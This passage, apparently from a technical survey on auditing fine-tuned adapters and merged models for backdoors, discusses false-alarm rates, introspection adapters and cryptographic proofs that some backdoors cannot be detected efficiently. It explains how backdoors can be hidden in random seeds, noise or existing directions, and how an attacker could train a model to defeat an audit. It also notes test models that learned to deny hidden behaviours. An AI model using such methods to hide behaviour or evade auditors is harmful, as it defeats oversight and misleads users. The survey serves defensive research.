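A false alarm rate of 11% sounds tolerable until one applies it to a whole repository. Suppose a site has 100,000 adapters and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector with a 90% detection rate and an 11% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the 100 backdoored adapters, but also 10,989 of the 99,900 clean ones. In general, if $p$ is the share of backdoored adapters, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged adapter really has a backdoor is

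$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.11} \approx 0.8\%$$

That is about 1 flag in 120. The numbers are illustrative, since the two rates match Hurtado's results for removed refusals, not backdoors, and the share of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption.

For half the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing a rate that low requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 50 clean adapters for each base model.

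The same detector is much more useful to an auditor who already has reasons for suspicion. If 1 in 10 adapters that came from unknown publishers and misstated their base model had a backdoor, almost half the flags would be real. A pass is also mildly reassuring, since in the example it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,900. But this assumes that 90% of backdoored adapters are caught, which won't hold for an adapter that an attacker has tested against the detector to make sure it passes.

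### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

A flag would be easier to check if it came with a description of what the adapter had learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get such descriptions from the models themselves. They fine-tuned many copies of a base model, each with a behaviour of their choosing, and then trained one further adapter that makes all of them state what they learned. If $\theta_i$ is a fine-tuned model, $\tau$ the introspection adapter and $y_i$ the correct description, training minimises the average error of the combined model's answers:

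$$\min_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_i \oplus \tau,\ y_i)\big]$$

The auditor then adds $\tau$ to a new fine-tune of the same base and asks the combined model what it has learned. (Here $\tau$ is the adapter, not a task vector, and $\oplus$ means adding it to the model's weights.) *Introspection Adapters* reports that an investigating agent did better on the 56 AuditBench models with this tool than with any other tool tested, even though those models had learned to deny their hidden behaviours.

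Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an introspection adapter trained on Shenoy and colleagues' collection of 520 fine-tuned models soon memorises them instead of learning to describe new ones. WaXup creates extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and combining their descriptions, so most of the models the adapter trains on can be merges.

Boëlle and colleagues asked each AuditBench model 50 questions about itself and measured the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour. WaXup raised this share by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. For the hardest group of models, the share rose by only 0.36 points and stayed below 10%. Boëlle and colleagues' version of the original method left out a later training stage that Shenoy and colleagues used, so the 15% doesn't show introspection adapters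 at their best. But even at 20%, the auditor has to work out which one in five answers names the behaviour.

The results were much better in a test with actual triggers. Each model behaved like a fan of some subject, such as Star Wars, only when the prompt began with a certain phrase. Introspection adapters trained on 4,660 of these models scored close to the maximum at naming the subjects of 100 new ones, with or without WaXup, and didn't need the trigger. However, all the models followed one template, and the question, "What topic have you been trained on?", indicated what kind of answer to give. A backdoor of an unexpected kind would be much harder to elicit.

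WaXup trains on merged models, but all three of its benchmarks consist of single fine-tunes, so we don't yet know whether it can describe a backdoor diluted in a merge. It also needs a new introspection adapter for every base model. The AuditBench models had learned to resist questioning but not an introspection adapter, and an attacker with a copy of the adapter could train a model against it. Boëlle and colleagues mention that an auditor could keep the adapter private, but that wouldn't stop an attacker from rewriting a full model's weights, which was enough to defeat the self-description audit that Merrill and Medley tested.

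### GPT-6 Astra as a reader of weights

In late 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, could look at the raw weights of small networks and tell what they did. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, checked whether it could also audit models this way. They gave Astra pairs of weight files as plain text, without letting it run any code, and asked which of the two was the bad one:

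| Bad model in the pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Small language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Small language model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that always lies or always runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Random guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only 1% of the time, so Astra probably detected something about the malicious personas. But that test had only two malicious and two harmless adapters, and Astra may have detected a peculiarity of one of them. The backdoored adapters inserted malicious links or refused all help when a keyword appeared. Astra did no better than chance on these, and in 64 attempts it never identified the keyword or the behaviour.

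Even its perfect score came from a mistake. The model poisoned throughout its training wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra found that some rare tokens had been trained in this model but not in the clean one, and took them for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think they were more likely traces of the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. The two models had also been trained separately from the start, so they differed far more than a fine-tune differs from its base.

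Goworek and colleagues did all this in a three-day sprint with very small models, and they expect an agent with programming tools to do better. Such an agent could compute the same differences, directions and token lists as a human auditor, but those methods would still miss the same backdoors.

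## Proofs that some small, spread-out changes cannot be found efficiently

An auditor who decodes a weight difference usually starts with its strongest directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues read the top four in each matrix, and Zhong and Raghunathan monitored the top 20. This method finds a backdoor only if it is among the larger changes, and the size of a change is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

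Suppose a weight difference has singular values 10, 8, 6, 5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 225.25, of which the last contributes 0.25, or 0.11%. An auditor who inspects only the top four directions misses the fifth. But a direction's effect also depends on the input. An activation of length 1 along the first direction changes the layer's output by 10 units, and so does an activation of length 20 along the fifth. If ordinary text almost never activates the fifth direction and the trigger activates it strongly, the smallest change has a large effect on inputs containing the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have.

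A change can also be tiny at every weight, leaving no unusually large entries for an auditor to find, and still have a large effect on certain inputs. Suppose 10,000 weights feed one hidden unit and each moves by 0.001. If the inputs are ones and minus ones in random order, most of the small effects cancel, and the unit's result typically changes by about 0.1. If the signs of the inputs match the signs of the changes, the effects add up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

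Experiments on trained models confirm that small singular values can matter. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), researchers removed singular values from language models' weight matrices, a tenth at a time. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage, but in some MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth made the models' predictions worse than removing a tenth from the middle. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes a similar case for the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token scores, but also cites work in which removing the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values hardly affected accuracy. All these experiments used complete weight matrices, not differences between a fine-tune and its base, and none involved backdoors. They give a reason not to ignore small directions, but they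 aren't evidence that backdoors are usually hidden there.

Cryptographers have proved that for some models, no efficient method can find the backdoor. An auditor who examines every direction instead of just the top few can therefore still miss it.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor, which one can picture as a game. Somebody tosses a coin and, depending on the result, hands a tester either a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester examines it and guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is

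$$\text{advantage} = \big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\big|$$

A tester who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

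In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, while in the white-box version the tester gets all the weights. White-box undetectability is therefore a much stronger property, and a proof of black-box undetectability does not rule out that an auditor could find the backdoor by comparing weights.

The definition also depends on what counts as a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest training procedure, so the proof doesn't apply to publishers who train their models differently. Each proof assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, which nobody has proved. The guarantee concerns what happens as models grow, so it usually doesn't give a number for a model of a particular size.

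### Backdoors that output comparisons cannot find

The first theorem in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper applies to every classifier, however it was trained. If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an adversary can give the classifier a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. This means that even a tester who has the original model for comparison can't efficiently find any input on which the two models disagree. With a secret key, the adversary can slightly alter any input so that the backdoored model misclassifies it. Other people can't produce new triggered inputs, even after seeing many examples.

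An auditor could not find the backdoor by comparing such a model's outputs with those of a genuine original, however many inputs they tried. Comparing weights would work much better, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues note that such a person could easily discover it (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026).

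Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability, but only for two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. The result holds even if the tester has the training data as well as all the weights. In both kinds, the hidden layer's weights are random, and training does not change them. The proof for Random Fourier Features networks relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for random ReLU networks relies on the assumption that Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noise, is hard.

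To backdoor these networks, the adversary follows the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A trainer could therefore prove that they ran the right algorithm on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers.

The Fourier backdoor also gives an adversary little advantage. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. The proof that the backdoor cannot be found efficiently still holds.

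### Larger networks, with conditions

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and any training procedure, provided that honest publishers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. They assume a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, after which no efficient algorithm can tell apart two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs.

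Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". Publishers don't normally release open models in obfuscated form. An auditor who received an obfuscated network in place of a declared fine-tune would immediately see that its layers didn't correspond to the base model's.

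Bogdanov and colleagues proved something stronger for a narrower class of networks. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would do little better than chance. The proof measures how much the honest and backdoored procedures differ in the models they produce. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the two kinds of model, the total variation distance is

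$$d_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

The advantage of the best possible test equals this distance. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, the distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and $m = 100$, this bound would be 0.01, so the best test would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

The network's first layer must consist of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's own inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

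Unlike the backdoors in the whale models, this one lets the adversary find two very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the model treated a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version as more alike than two ordinary pictures of boots. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use the same property to prove that they trained a model.

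In both these networks and Goldwasser and colleagues' random networks, the adversary plants the backdoor in numbers drawn before training starts. If someone published such a network as a base model, every fine-tune that left the layer containing those numbers fixed would inherit them. Subtracting the base would then give zero at that layer and fail to reveal the backdoor.

### A backdoor hidden in noise

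Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to the situation of someone who downloads a model. Their adversary starts with an ordinary trained image classifier and changes only some weights in its final, fully connected layers. The proof rests on Sparse PCA. In this problem, the tester gets a collection of random vectors and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

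$$\mathcal{N}(0,\ I) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{N}(0,\ I + \theta\, v v^{T})$$

Vectors from the first distribution are pure noise, while those from the second vary slightly more along a secret direction $v$ that involves only a few of the coordinates. The amount of extra variation is $\theta$. When $\theta$ is small enough, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two distributions apart. This difficulty follows from a well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

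Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling a backdoored classifier apart from copies of the original with random noise added, rather than from the original itself, is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, even with access to all the weights. Knowing the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them leaves noise in both cases. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the original, 0.503 in a noisy clean copy and 0.504 in a backdoored one. The differences from the original are 0.003 and 0.004, and neither looks more suspicious than the other.

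To show that the noisy copies are clean, they prove that a suitable amount of noise almost never changes the classifier's answer if the original scores that answer far enough above the others. In their tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of pictures, and accuracy differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

They tried the attack on three kinds of image model and three datasets, with ten runs of each combination. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, followed by the accuracy lost on clean pictures in percentage points:

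| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.5%, 6.1 lost | 93.5%, 8.5 lost | 99.6%, 0.2 lost |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.5%, 5.9 lost | 80.4%, 9.1 lost | 95.5%, 1.4 lost |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 75.0%, 7.9 lost | 60.8%, 7.0 lost | 70.8%, 0.4 lost |

The success rates above 93% were therefore limited to CIFAR-10 and one result on house numbers. On road signs, success rates also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

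The lost accuracy is a more serious problem for the claim that these models are undetectable. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the backdoor lowered it by between 5.9 and 9.1 points on average in the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could often have picked out the backdoored model with an ordinary accuracy test. This test is efficient, so the theorem implies that its advantage must disappear in large enough networks, but it evidently hadn't at these sizes. Choudhary and colleagues say they can't give an explicit rate at which the advantage shrinks. The Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy, so the test would be far less reliable for them.

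Choudhary and colleagues instead tried three published detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. Adding up their results over the nine combinations gives 90 backdoored models and 90 noisy clean ones:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy clean models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
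| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12. This slightly overstates how well the detectors did, because Choudhary and colleagues calculated the advantage separately for each combination and ignored its sign. With only ten models of each kind, even a useless detector would usually get a value above zero. Neural Cleanse was no better than guessing, while UNICORN may have detected something. None of the three detectors compares the suspect model with its original, so the experiment supports the theorem's pessimistic conclusion about trigger searches but doesn't test model diffing.

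### Directions that the model already has

Eggen and colleagues object that training in practice does not produce the noisy models that Choudhary and colleagues count as clean. Their own attack relies on directions that a trained classifier already uses to distinguish two classes, such as ships and trucks. They conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can tell the resulting model from an ordinary trained one. They limit this claim to testers who have no clean reference model and can't train one.

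The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer models. With the trigger, the backdoored models gave the adversary's answer 85% to 100% of the time, but clean models shown the same triggers also gave it 0% to 96% of the time. For one pair, cars and trucks, the backdoor raised the rate only from 91% to 95%. As with BadMerging, much of the weakness can already exist in a clean model, so no comparison would show it as a change.

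Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor for all 16 pairs. An auditor with the clean version of the same classifier would have a much easier task, since the two differ only in the output layer. The public base model might not be enough, because a classifier for a new set of classes needs a new output layer, and the base has no matching layer to subtract.

### What changes when the auditor has the exact parents

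Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not reject a model that does its job and has no backdoor. The noisy clean copies meet this standard, but any efficient detector that flags the backdoored models must flag these copies about as often. They anticipate the objection that such copies are unusual and reply that a counterexample doesn't have to be common. This is a good reply if the auditor must decide from the weights alone whether a model has a backdoor.

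But an auditor who has the exact parents of a declared merge can check whether the publisher followed the recipe. The recipe determines every weight, so any added noise is a mismatch, whether or not it hides a backdoor. The auditor can reject any model with noise, and an honest publisher can supply the file without it. The proof doesn't rule out this check because it concerns telling a noisy model with a backdoor from a noisy model without one, and both fail exact recomputation.

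This is an inference from the definitions, and none of the papers reports it. The table checks it against each paper. The last column assumes the auditor can calculate what the file should contain.

| Result | Models covered | What counts as clean | What exact recomputation would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Any honestly trained model | A mismatch, because the backdoor is visible in the weights |
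| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | The same training with honest random numbers | A mismatch, if the auditor knows which random numbers to expect |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any obfuscated network | Obfuscated honest models | A mismatch, unless the recipe includes obfuscation that the auditor can't repeat |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The same training with honest random numbers | A mismatch, if the auditor knows which random numbers to expect |
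| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Copies of the original with added noise | A mismatch, also for the clean copies |
| Eggen and colleagues, conjecture only | Image classifiers | Ordinary trained models, with no reference available | A mismatch in the output layer |

Even an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor inherited from a parent model. None of the theorems is about merged models, so they don't settle whether one of these backdoors would still work after merging dilutes it.

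The proofs matter more when an auditor has to accept variation that nobody can explain exactly. A rounding tolerance allows some such variation, as does a DARE merge with an unknown seed. A new fine-tune allows far more, because the auditor can't calculate what its weights should be, and comparing them with an attested base model shows only that they have changed.

Choudhary and colleagues' theorem doesn't carry over directly to fine-tunes. Honest fine-tuning doesn't add independent random noise to a model's weights, so an auditor might find such noise strange. To show that a backdoored fine-tune is undetectable, somebody would have to prove that it looks like honest fine-tunes of the same base model. Eggen and colleagues explain that this is difficult because nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. For the same reason, it is hard to prove that an auditor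 could always find the backdoor.

### Which results reach language models

Kalavasis and colleagues' proof is the only one of these that covers language models. It requires obfuscated models and a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. Because words are discrete, an adversary can't make the tiny numerical changes that work on pictures, so the trigger has to be hidden in the wording of the prompt. The theorem shows that such a backdoor is possible in principle under these assumptions, but it doesn't show that any language model people can download today has one.

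Choudhary and colleagues consider it an open question whether their attack has working triggers for language. Eggen and colleagues expect their attack to extend to language but tested it only on images. Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training adjusts the first layer of those models along with the rest.

Eggen and colleagues also cite work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors with a weaker property in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input that activates these backdoors, even with access to all the weights. But the backdoor's presence in the weights isn't fully hidden, so an auditor who can't find the trigger may still be able to detect that somebody altered the model.

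### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work more on repairs that don't require detection. They tested the simplest repair, further training on a small set of clean pictures. After 20 rounds, the attack success rate of ResNet-18 on house numbers had fallen from 80.4% to 3.1%, but the ConvNet and Vision Transformer backdoors on CIFAR-10 still worked more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived. A buyer who fine-tunes a model before testing it may therefore erase the most obvious warning sign, reduced accuracy, and leave the backdoor in place.

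Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a limit on this kind of repair in 2022. Any network has an equivalent version, one layer deeper and of similar size, that gradient descent (the standard training method) doesn't change. An auditor with the base model would at least notice the extra layer.

They also analyse a repair that averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the alteration that activates the backdoor, the trigger hardly changes the average. The model stays accurate only if similar inputs usually have similar correct answers. An adversary who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger alteration.

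*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its methods need only the model's outputs. They draw on random self-reducibility, which lets one work out the answer to a particular question from the answers to random ones.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model gives it for every input except 7, where it answers 100. A user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 52, and ask the model about 52 and 59 (52 + 7). The model answers 156 and 177, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never sends the model the trigger and doesn't need to know what it is.

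The guarantee depends on a property of the correct answers, which an attacker can't change, and not on the model, so it holds even against backdoors that nobody can detect. But the method only works for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. It is hard to see an equivalent for a chatbot, where a question can have many good answers and no formula connects them to the answers to randomly chosen other questions.
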